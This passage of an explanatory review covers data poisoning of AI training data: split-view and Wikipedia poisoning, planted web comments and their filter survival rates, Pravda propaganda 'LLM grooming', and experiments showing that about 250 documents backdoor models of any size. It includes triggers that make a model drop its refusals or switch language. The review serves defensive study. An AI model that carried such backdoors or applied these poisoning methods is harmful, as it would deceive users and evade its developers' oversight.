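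Both proposals rely on somebody noticing the edit, so they would work less well for articles with few readers and languages with few moderators. They would not help if an attacker's changes looked harmless to people but affected a model.

### What maintainers and governments have done since

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten original datasets. By the time of the revised paper, six datasets came with SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that sent about three-quarters of the requests to their domains, and published backup hashes for datasets whose original or nearly original images they had.

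Users still have to turn the check on. According to the PyPI page for *img2dataset* 1.47.0, the program by default calculates a hash for each image but doesn't compare it with anything. The page recommends verification for people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the images that fail are still good. An older example suggests that few people check hashes even when they are available. FaceScrub and PubFig had already published hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset could check them.

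Newer datasets differ in whether they include cryptographic hashes. The three datasets from 2023 in Carlini and colleagues' table had none. *DataComp*, which cites their paper, introduced CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs that includes a SHA-256 hash of each image as a safeguard against poisoning. CommonPool has the same basic weakness as LAION's lists, since every user has to download the images from the original addresses. Its links came from web archives of 2014 to 2022, so many domains have had years to expire. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), which audited CommonPool for personal data, reported that people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. Those are downloads of the lists from Hugging Face, so they can't be compared with the 800 image downloads that Carlini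 and colleagues counted.

LAION withdrew its largest dataset, LAION-5B, in December 2023 after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse material in it, and issued a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) describes the new version as a dataset of text and links to images, so a user who downloads it today still depends on whoever controls the linked addresses.

Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before Carlini and colleagues published their paper. The paper reports no change to the snapshots, and guidance that several governments issued in May 2025 still describes them as taken twice a month at known times. The guidance is only weak evidence of Wikimedia's current practice, because its account of the attack comes from the paper.

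The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance uses Carlini and colleagues' names for both attacks and repeats their prices of $60 and $1,000. It also says that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia, although that figure was a cautious estimate for a single round of edits, not a maximum.

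Most of the recommendations follow the paper. The agencies advise maintainers to publish a hash for every item, periodically download everything again and review any changes. They advise users to discard any item whose hash does not match. In the section on split-view poisoning, they do not mention how much harmless data this check would remove, although the CC3M test suggests that it could be more than half. For Wikipedia and similar sources, the agencies recommend random or longer snapshots and advise users to accept only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

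None of this is compulsory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. These organisations mostly use AI systems, but the fixes depend largely on the people who maintain datasets and write download programs.

The agencies have less advice for developers who train on general web crawls. Nobody has a trusted original version of the web to compare a crawl with, and a page can change completely for innocent reasons. The agencies repeat Carlini and colleagues' suggestion that a developer could trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. NSA advises organisations that cannot properly vet web-crawled data to avoid using it until there are better ways to establish trust.

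## Does planted web text reach the training set?

Many websites publish comments from the public, so an outsider can add text to their pages without buying a domain or timing an edit. The text reaches a model only if a crawler copies the page, the developer's software keeps the comment when extracting the page's text, and the page passes the filters for low-quality material. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) followed simulated comments through these steps, which Carlini and colleagues had not done with poisoned text.

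### From comment to corpus

Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the comment has got through the earlier steps:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters).

Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive for signs of comment software and found them on 3.4% of the pages. They then replaced real comments in the saved copies with planted ones, so nothing went onto a live website. Each planted comment was a question with an answer, and the average length was 37.5 words. They extracted and filtered the text with the tools behind Dolma 3, an open dataset for training the Olmo 3 language models.

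| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English-language check | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the measured rates gives an inclusion rate of 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction reports 0.15%.

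The filters evaluate whole pages, so a short comment has little effect on the result. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. Whether a comment passes the filters seems to depend mainly on the page it appears on.

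### How many comments would an attacker need?

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 comments into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comments. An attacker who skipped them would need to post about 6,300 comments, because about 4% of the comments on suitable pages reach the corpus. Carlini and colleagues' estimate for Wikipedia implies that getting 250 poisoned articles into the corpus would take about 3,800 edits.

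Souly and colleagues put their 250 poisoned documents directly into the training data, and state that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack. News coverage often leaves out the step of getting posted text into the training data. ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, wrote that attackers "need only to post 250 poisoned documents online" to plant a backdoor in a model of any size. But at Graf and colleagues' rates, about ten of 250 comments posted on suitable pages would end up in the corpus.

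Even the estimate of 6,300 comments is probably too low. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment software, only 23% let people post without creating an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03% and the attacker would have to try about 820,000 pages. Moderators and spam filters would also delete some comments. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own WordPress installations with default settings, though WordPress ran on 85% of the pages in that count. Their simulation also started from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so it doesn't account for the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears.

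The result also depends heavily on the filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran a sample of unfiltered Common Crawl pages through reproductions of three other published pipelines. C4's filters kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb's kept 8.7% and DCLM-baseline's kept only 0.2%. Dolma 3's filters discard most non-English pages, so estimates based on Dolma 3 are weak evidence about models trained in other languages. Graf and colleagues suspect that smaller languages are easier to poison because the poisoned text competes with less other text, but they did not test this.

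A comment is also much shorter than the documents in Souly and colleagues' 250-document experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens. A 37.5-word comment has about 50 tokens, and the rest of the page is ordinary text. So 250 comments would contain about 12,500 poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in the experiment. Graf and colleagues did not test whether 250 comments could plant a backdoor.

### Advertisements and synthetic rewriting

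Anyone can also pay an advertising network to put text on many websites. Graf and colleagues studied programmatic advertisements, which an automated auction selects while a page loads. Common Crawl stores each page as the server sends it, without running the code that fetches the advertisement. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

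A crawler that runs the page's code does little better. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser, 76% of the advertising slots filled with a frame from another website. Browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the page for security, so the advertiser's words did not become part of the page's text. Another 6% of slots contained text, but all of it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code. The study left out sponsored articles and advertisements that publishers place themselves, because the publisher controls what appears, which makes them hard for an attacker to use on a large scale.

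Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed the filters, planted one of four kinds of poison in each, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages paragraph by paragraph.

| Planted text | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
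| A trigger followed by random characters | Both the trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the user's question | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived on 70% of pages, but usually without the trigger, so paraphrasing usually breaks the link between trigger and answer that a backdoor depends on. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker who needed 250 surviving copies of the gibberish poison would have to try more than 15 million pages instead of 190,000. An ordinary claim in fluent English is much harder to remove this way, because a good paraphrase keeps its meaning.

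### Training on the planted claims

Graf and colleagues therefore used claims about companies to test the effect on models. They wrote 60 short exchanges for each of three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. Every exchange favoured the attacker's preferred company for reasons such as safety or cost. They used 40 of each 60 as poison and kept 20 for testing. This is a targeted attack because it uses no trigger.

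The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, using about 40 tokens of Dolma 3 web text per parameter. Poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety data, a stage known as instruction tuning. To measure preference, they compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference, and models trained without poison scored between 51% and 57%.

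The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the score when the exchanges had "User" and "Assistant" labels.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.01% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.01% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
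| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the effect before tuning was almost four times as large in the largest model as in the smallest. But the largest model also trained on 20 times as much text, so at the same rate its training data contained about 520,000 poisoned tokens instead of 26,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of model size from that of more poison. At 50 tokens per comment, 520,000 tokens is roughly 10,000 comments, and 26,000 is roughly 500. At Graf and colleagues' rates, someone would have to post about 260,000 comments to get 10,000 into the corpus, even if every site accepted them.

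Instruction tuning removed more of the effect from the larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift in preference, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The decline with size was uneven, since the 709-million-parameter model kept less than the 1.3-billion-parameter one. The remaining shifts of one to three points may be partly due to chance, because the scores rely on 20 test exchanges per pair of companies and have no margins of error.

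The labels also mattered after tuning. Graf and colleagues repeated the 0.1% experiment with "Q" and "A" as labels, and with no labels, which is closest to how people write comments. Before tuning, all three formats shifted preferences by 17 to 21 points. In the largest model after tuning, the "Q" and "A" format still added 2.2 points, but the format without labels had no positive effect. The test measures the probabilities the model assigns to prepared answers, so even a clear shift would not mean that a chatbot recommends Boeing whenever someone asks about aircraft.

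### How much of a corpus is Wikipedia?

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. To poison that much, however, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the archive that has comments. The comparison also mixes a share of pages before filtering (0.13%) with a share of documents in a finished dataset (0.067%).

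Wikipedia's small share also limits how much of the corpus an attacker could poison by frontrunning. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. If the same fraction of Dolma 3's Wikipedia documents were edited, the edited documents would make up 0.065 × 0.067%, or about 0.004%, of the corpus.

Souly and colleagues give a much higher figure, 0.27% of the original Dolma dataset, and credit the argument to Carlini and colleagues. The calculation appears in Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, who multiplied the same 6.5% by 4.3%, which they give as Wikipedia's share of the data used to train OLMo. (The product is closer to 0.28%.)

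The two results differ about sixtyfold because they are based on very different figures for Wikipedia's share of the training data. Part of the gap may come from comparing two versions of Dolma, and part from the units, since 0.067% is a share of documents while Zhang, Rando and colleagues apply their percentages to tokens. Developers also sometimes repeat Wikipedia during training, which raises its share of the text the model is trained on.

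Even so, 4.3% looks too high. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, which they describe as about 5% of the full dataset. The full dataset would then have about 2 trillion tokens, and 4.3% of that is 86 billion. English Wikipedia has only about 5 billion words, so every article would have to appear more than ten times to reach that share.

Both calculations also count an edited article as entirely poisoned, but an edit to one paragraph affects a much smaller share of the tokens.

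The difference matters because Zhang, Rando and colleagues used the 0.27% figure to argue that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a pretraining dataset. If Wikipedia made up the same share of the dataset as it does of Dolma 3, edits to 6.5% of its articles would give the attacker less than a twentieth of that 0.1%. This shortfall would not matter to an attacker who needs only a fixed number of poisoned articles, regardless of the dataset's size.

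### Protest tools in public datasets

Some people now publish text to spoil AI training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes supporters who hope that less reliable models will discourage companies from scraping creative work. But the article argues that other people could be harmed, because systems used by hospitals or banks often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks.

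To judge whether such a campaign has worked, researchers need to know whether the text entered a training set and whether it changed a model's behaviour, and publication alone doesn't establish either. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced the output of protest tools through public archives to look for evidence that it had entered a training set.

One of these tools, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Another, Poison Fountain, produces text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to crawlers in place of their own pages. When the researchers checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand, they found at least one defect in 68%. One of its texts was a fluent baseball report about a team that does not exist.

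Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used Reddit posts to identify eight public addresses that people had described as serving this kind of material. They then downloaded every page that Common Crawl had stored from those addresses between January and June 2026. The archive contained generated text from three of the addresses, totalling 564 different documents. Nepenthes accounted for 495 of these, a blogger's home-made maze for 55 and Poison Fountain for 14. The tools' developers ran all three addresses. The archive contained no pages from the only independent Poison Fountain site among the eight.

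The researchers also found a Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a public training dataset that draws on Common Crawl archives up to June 2025. Two of those archives had captured 36 pages of the maze, and the researchers found one of them among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from these two archives. Its timestamp matched that of the archived copy to the second. This is direct evidence that text from a protest tool can reach a public training dataset, although the researchers did not train a model on it.

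Filters might not stop much larger amounts of planted text. In the researchers' tests, 13% of Poison Fountain's prose passed FineWeb's filters and 51% passed C4's, but only 0.1% passed DCLM-baseline's. Of its code, 93.6% passed the filters for the training data of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, compared with 95% of ordinary code from GitHub. Those filters work on files from code repositories, so the result would matter only if somebody uploaded the poisoned code to one. The filters removed documents because of their format, never because their contents were false.

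The movement's present output is unlikely to make a large model worse in general. Poison Fountain's errors cover many subjects and have no trigger. Halder and colleagues found that general damage depended on the share of poison in the data, and fourteen documents are a negligible share of any web-scale corpus.

Reddit users also show limited interest in data poisoning. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 931,640 posts from communities that discuss AI and found 3,312 that described some action against AI. Of those, 151 concerned data poisoning, a count that excludes most posts about image tools such as Nightshade. In the community devoted to Poison Fountain, the tool's developer wrote more than half of the posts with a known author.

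### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian propaganda sites, republishes Kremlin-friendly material in dozens of languages. La Nación's *Advierten por posibles infiltraciones de propagandas rusas en inteligencias artificiales* cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, that the network produced 3.6 million articles in 2024. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR, which counted more than 800,000 articles on the network's German site over three years and concluded that they were aimed mainly at chatbots. Researchers call flooding the web to influence chatbots "LLM grooming".

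In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of cases. La Nación reports that when NewsGuard tested the chatbots again in January 2026, some had improved but others still spread false information.

These tests do not show that anyone had poisoned the models, because a chatbot that searches the web can find an article and repeat its claims without having been trained on it. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that seven of the ten chatbots named specific Pravda articles as their sources. How often chatbots cite the network varies between tests. In NDR's test, they named it as a source in only two of 30 queries.

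The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, attributes part of the problem to "data voids", subjects on which a search returns few results. On these subjects, propaganda can make up most of the text a chatbot retrieves, even if it is a tiny fraction of the web.

The same caution applies to a 2026 study by Demos, a British think tank, which tested how five AI models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% explicitly refuted them. Demos warned of "RAG poisoning", or placing false material on apparently reliable sites for chatbots to find when they search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model reads retrieved documents before it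 answers. RAG poisoning is closer to prompt injection than to data poisoning because it does not involve training.

Leaked plans suggest that some propagandists also want to influence training itself. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the plans, which came from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, UK and EU sanctions. They included copies of Wikipedia and reference websites built to be scraped into AI datasets. One operation aimed at Germany called for more than 200,000 web pages. The plans do not show that any developer trained on such pages.

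The Pravda network probably publishes enough text to influence a model if most of it reaches the training set. If its 3.6 million articles averaged 300 tokens, they would contain about 1.1 billion tokens, or 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, that share changed the preferences of small models, though their largest model kept a shift of only about three points after instruction tuning. Filtering and deduplication would reduce the share, especially for a network that mostly republishes material from elsewhere.

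To show that the network had changed a model, researchers would first need to find the network's articles in the training data. They could then switch off web search and compare the model's answers with those of a similar model trained without the articles. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could trace a protest page into FineWeb because both the dataset and its source are public. Companies that run commercial crawlers do not publish what they fetch or store, so outsiders cannot trace pages into the training data of most of the chatbots that NewsGuard tested.

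## Does the number or the share of poisoned documents decide success?

An attacker needs to place enough text in a training set to change the model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the tokens and trained all their models on the same amount of text, regardless of size. Larger models normally train on more text, so the experiment couldn't show whether a fixed number of poisoned documents loses its effect as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues designed their study to test this.

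### Pretraining 72 models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on Chinchilla-optimal datasets, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Larger models were also trained on more clean text, so to separate the effects of model size and the amount of clean text, the researchers trained the two smallest models on half and twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount as well. They trained 72 models in total, with three amounts of poison and three training runs for each of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

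None of the models learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, while all four sizes learned it from 250. In Anthropic's charts for 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began to respond to the trigger after about 45% of its training. The poisoned documents were spread evenly through the data, so it had processed roughly 110 of them by then. The two largest models began to respond after 55% to 60% of training (roughly 140 to 150 poisoned documents), and the smallest after about 75% (roughly 190). With 500 documents, all four models began to respond after 20% to 25% of training (100 to 125 poisoned documents).

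These figures suggest that 100 documents failed because training ended around when a response to the trigger would have begun. They are also evidence against the idea that clean text dilutes the poison. The smallest model had the highest poisoning rate, yet it needed the most poisoned documents and ended with the weakest backdoor. Its perplexity rose by about 240 after the trigger, compared with 400 or more in the other models.

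Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could hide some dilution in the main comparison. The extra runs help to rule this out. The 600-million-parameter model began to respond at about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model behaved the same way with 20, 40 and 80 billion. These runs show no sign of dilution, though they cover only a fourfold range of clean data.

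### Language switching and crowded batches

Producing random text might be unusually easy to teach a model, so the researchers also planted the backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had published copies saved throughout its training, and starting from one of these took much less computation than training from scratch.

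In one set of runs, Souly and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained at lower rates had processed much more clean text by the time they had seen a given number of poisoned samples, but the attack succeeded about as often at that point.

They also took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each one on batches made entirely of poisoned samples. A batch is the group of examples the training algorithm processes before it adjusts the parameters once. All three copies had the same learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Each copy switched to German reliably after four poisoned batches, although the last had learned from four times as much clean text as the first.

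Four Pythia batches contain about 4,100 samples, far more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Crowding the poisoned samples into so few batches may explain part of the gap. A thousand poisoned samples in one batch influence only one adjustment to the model, rather than the thousand they would influence if each were in a different batch. When Souly and colleagues filled 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch with poison, the higher shares required more poisoned samples to reach the same success rate. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour. An outsider's documents would rarely end up in the same batch, so crowding would not normally weaken a real attack.

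Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor. The researchers tested three mixtures of poisoned and clean data, following each with at least 1,700 steps of clean training. The success rate fell slowly in every case but at different speeds, and three mixtures were too few to explain why. In a separate run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further loss took longer than the last. Near-trigger accuracy, which the poison had lowered, soon recovered. A backdoor planted early in training may therefore end up weaker but more precise, and harder for a developer to find by accident.

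### Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the size of the fine-tuning dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples predicted success much better than their share did. The model still refused harmful requests that came without the trigger.

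GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results when the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service. To make it switch to German at least 80% of the time, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those poisoned examples made up 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The position of the poison also mattered:

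- Random mixing with the clean data worked best.
- Poison at the start mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor.
- Poison at the end worked with 100 or more examples if the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if the learning rate fell steadily towards the end of training, as it often does in practice.

In the Llama tests, the clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions. The examples most likely to counteract the poison were harmful requests followed by refusals, and the researchers always included as many of these as poisoned examples. The tests therefore show that unrelated clean data does not dilute a backdoor, but the researchers did not test the effect of adding a hundred times as many refusals.

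### Formulas fitted to the results

In an appendix, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of simple operations and keeps a short formula that fits the data. For Llama, with D examples in the dataset and β of them poisoned, it found

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × D^(−0.86^β).

According to this formula, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 for a 50% success rate, and about 20 among 100,000. A hundredfold increase in dataset size therefore raises the number needed by only about three.

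The formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo's language switching is (2/D)^(0.9^β), which also implies that the number of poisoned examples needed grows slowly with the size of the dataset. It gives 80% success at 32 poisoned examples among 1,000 and 37 among 100,000, well below the 50 to 90 that the runs required. Rounding could explain the gap, since a small change to 0.9 changes the result a lot. The formula is more useful for estimating how slowly the required number grows than for estimating the number itself.

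The formula for Pythia contains no dataset size at all:

attack success rate ≈ 0.0047^(0.37^β).

β seems to count fully poisoned batches instead of samples, because the formula gives 90% success at β = 4, which matches the experiment. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well, and that adding or removing a few data points could change which one the program selects. The formulas summarise the tested range and are a poor basis for predictions about datasets of trillions of tokens.

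### A toy model of count and share

A deliberately simple toy model shows why a count might matter for some attacks and a share for others. Suppose that n training examples contain a certain phrase. In k of them, which are poisoned, the attacker's text comes next, and in the other n − k something normal does. If the model gives the attacker's text a probability of q, its average error on these examples is

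−(k/n) log q − (1 − k/n) log(1 − q).

This is lowest when q = k/n. A model that fits its training data well therefore learns to produce the attacker's text with probability near k/n, the poisoned share of the examples that contain this phrase. Examples without the phrase do not appear in the formula.

If a trigger is a nonsense phrase that nobody else uses, every example containing it is poisoned, so k/n is 1 regardless of corpus size. For a widely discussed subject, the number of clean examples grows with the corpus. If a phrase occurs in one of every million documents, a corpus of 20 million documents has 20 clean examples and a corpus of 400 million has 400. To give their text a 50% chance, the attacker needs as many poisoned documents as clean ones, which means 20 in the smaller corpus and 400 in the larger.

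The 100-document runs show that planting a backdoor with a unique trigger takes more than one document, although the toy model, taken literally, implies that one is enough. Each example changes the parameters only slightly, so the model needs some minimum number of repetitions, which was between 100 and 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. An attacker with a unique trigger only has to reach that minimum, while one whose trigger phrase also appears in clean documents has to outweigh those clean examples as well. An attacker who wants to worsen ordinary text has nearly the whole corpus to outweigh, and Halder and colleagues found that this kind of damage depends on the poison's share.

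Earlier results on image models fit the toy model's main distinction. The success of Carlini and Terzis's backdoor depended mainly on the number of poisoned pairs, while the amount of poison Nightshade needed rose with the number of clean pictures of the concept. However, the toy model greatly overestimates that amount. It predicts that a 90% chance of success requires nine poisoned samples for every clean one, but Nightshade needed about one for every 50. The toy model weights all examples equally, whereas each Nightshade sample has more influence than a clean one.

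*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a more careful theory, based on a single artificial neuron, of how strong a trigger must be when a share π of the data is poisoned. As π shrinks, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the neuron cannot learn new features of the data. If it can, it develops a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4).

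The poison's share fell by a factor of about 22 between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest Chinchilla-optimal datasets. Under these two rules, the trigger would have to be 4.7 or 2.2 times as strong to compensate. In this theory, dilution matters much less when the model learns features, but it still matters, so the theory does not fully explain why a constant number of poisoned documents would be enough. The theory also does not yet cover training on a finite number of samples.

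### False claims about medicine

Medical misinformation works without a trigger and competes with a large amount of accurate text, so the toy model predicts that the amount of poison required grows with the corpus. Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, studied such an attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) because models learn from web text that nobody has verified.

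*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes an attack that replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. The model's harmful completions then rose by 4.8% in response to prompts designed to elicit them, while its scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The review describes the attack as cheap and technically simple.

One would expect a targeted attack to leave benchmark scores unchanged, because a general test of language ability contains few questions about the medical topics the attacker chose. A hospital that selected a poisoned model by these scores would have no warning.

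The 0.001% figure is close to the shares in the gibberish experiment, but if an attacker needs the same share at every scale, the amount of poison has to grow with the corpus. In Souly and colleagues' smallest Chinchilla-optimal dataset, 0.001% is 120,000 tokens, or about 70 documents of the length they used. In their largest, it is 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 documents.

A small share of a whole corpus can be a much larger share of the text on one subject. If a medical topic made up 0.01% of the clean text, poison equal to 0.001% of the corpus would be about a tenth of the training text on that topic. The article's supplement counts mentions of medical concepts in The Pile, a public text collection, and most come from biomedical papers and abstracts. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, while names of specific medicines are among the rarest.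 Under the toy model, false claims about an obscure medicine would need far less poison than false claims about depression.

Alber and colleagues' main result is consistent with this prediction but does not test it. The result gives an average increase in harm at a single share of poisoned text, so it can't show whether the same number of false articles would have worked equally well in a larger corpus. To find out, researchers would have to keep the false articles the same and add clean text, some of it about the same medicines.

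Graf and colleagues' experiments with claims about companies give mixed evidence. At a fixed poisoning rate, the poison and the clean mentions of each company should grow together, so the toy model predicts the same effect at every model size. Before instruction tuning, the effect was roughly the same across model sizes at the highest poisoning rate, but it grew with model size at the lowest. The smaller models may have had fewer poisoned examples than the necessary minimum.

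### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about dataset size. They ask how many poisoned samples the best possible defence could withstand. Suppose the most efficient learner needs m clean samples to classify a particular input correctly. They conjecture that, with a training set of N samples, no defence can guarantee the right answer for that input once the number of poisoned samples reaches N/m, up to a constant factor.

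For example, if a learner needs 500 images to recognise a certain road sign, the lethal dose is around 100 images in a training set of 50,000 and around 1,000 in a set of 500,000. The lethal dose grows in proportion to the dataset, so its share stays at about one image in 500.

The reasoning is that a learner needs at least m samples, and when N/m of the N samples are poisoned, a random group of m contains one poisoned sample on average. A related argument suggests that defenders can come close to this limit. A developer could divide the data into N/m groups (100 in the road-sign example), train a separate model on each and let the models vote. Each added image affects only one model, so the attacker would have to corrupt about half of them, provided the rest are right.

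Wang and colleagues also describe the trade-off using two possible worlds that call for different answers. The less the worlds differ, the more data a learner needs to tell them apart, and the smaller the share of the training set an attacker has to change to make them indistinguishable. If they differ in only 1% of the examples they produce, the learner needs on the order of 100 examples, and the attacker can hide the difference by changing about 1% of the training set.

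The conjecture assumes a powerful attacker, who knows what clean data looks like and can remove samples as well as insert them. An outsider who posts web pages can usually only insert them. Wang and colleagues proved the relationship for three simplified kinds of classification problem. In one of them, each of M possible inputs has its own unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise. It needs on the order of M samples before it is likely to have seen a given input. A dataset of N samples contains about N/M clean copies of that input, and an attacker who relabels enough of them succeeds. The lethal dose here is therefore proportional to the number of clean examples about the target, as in the toy model.

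The conjecture is consistent with the gibberish experiment. It sets a limit on how much poison *any* defence could tolerate, and Souly and colleagues trained their models normally, with no defence. An undefended model could fail at 250 documents even if the limit were 1,000 or 100,000. A training method would contradict the conjecture if it withstood far more poison than the limit allows.

Together, the two results suggest that ordinary pretraining does not use a possible advantage of large datasets. In earlier theoretical work that Wang and colleagues discuss, Gao and colleagues found that a defender can withstand poison whose amount grows more slowly than the dataset. A fixed count of 250 documents does not grow, so a developer with enough data should in principle be able to resist it. But the voting defence would require training many separate language models, each on a small part of the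 corpus, and running all of them for every answer. That would be expensive, and each model would probably be worse than one trained on everything.

The conjecture also applies to only one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the effectiveness of attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. In these attacks, the same poisoned samples have to harm many inputs, and samples that cause an error on one input may not affect another.

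### Tests of the fixed count in 2026

*TARE* (2026), a study of methods for removing backdoors, reproduced the threshold on a small scale. In Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, attack success levelled off at 250 poisoned documents, and adding more did not strengthen the model's response to the trigger. The test used only one model size, so it supports the figure of 250 for a simple backdoor but not the claim that the figure stays constant as models grow.

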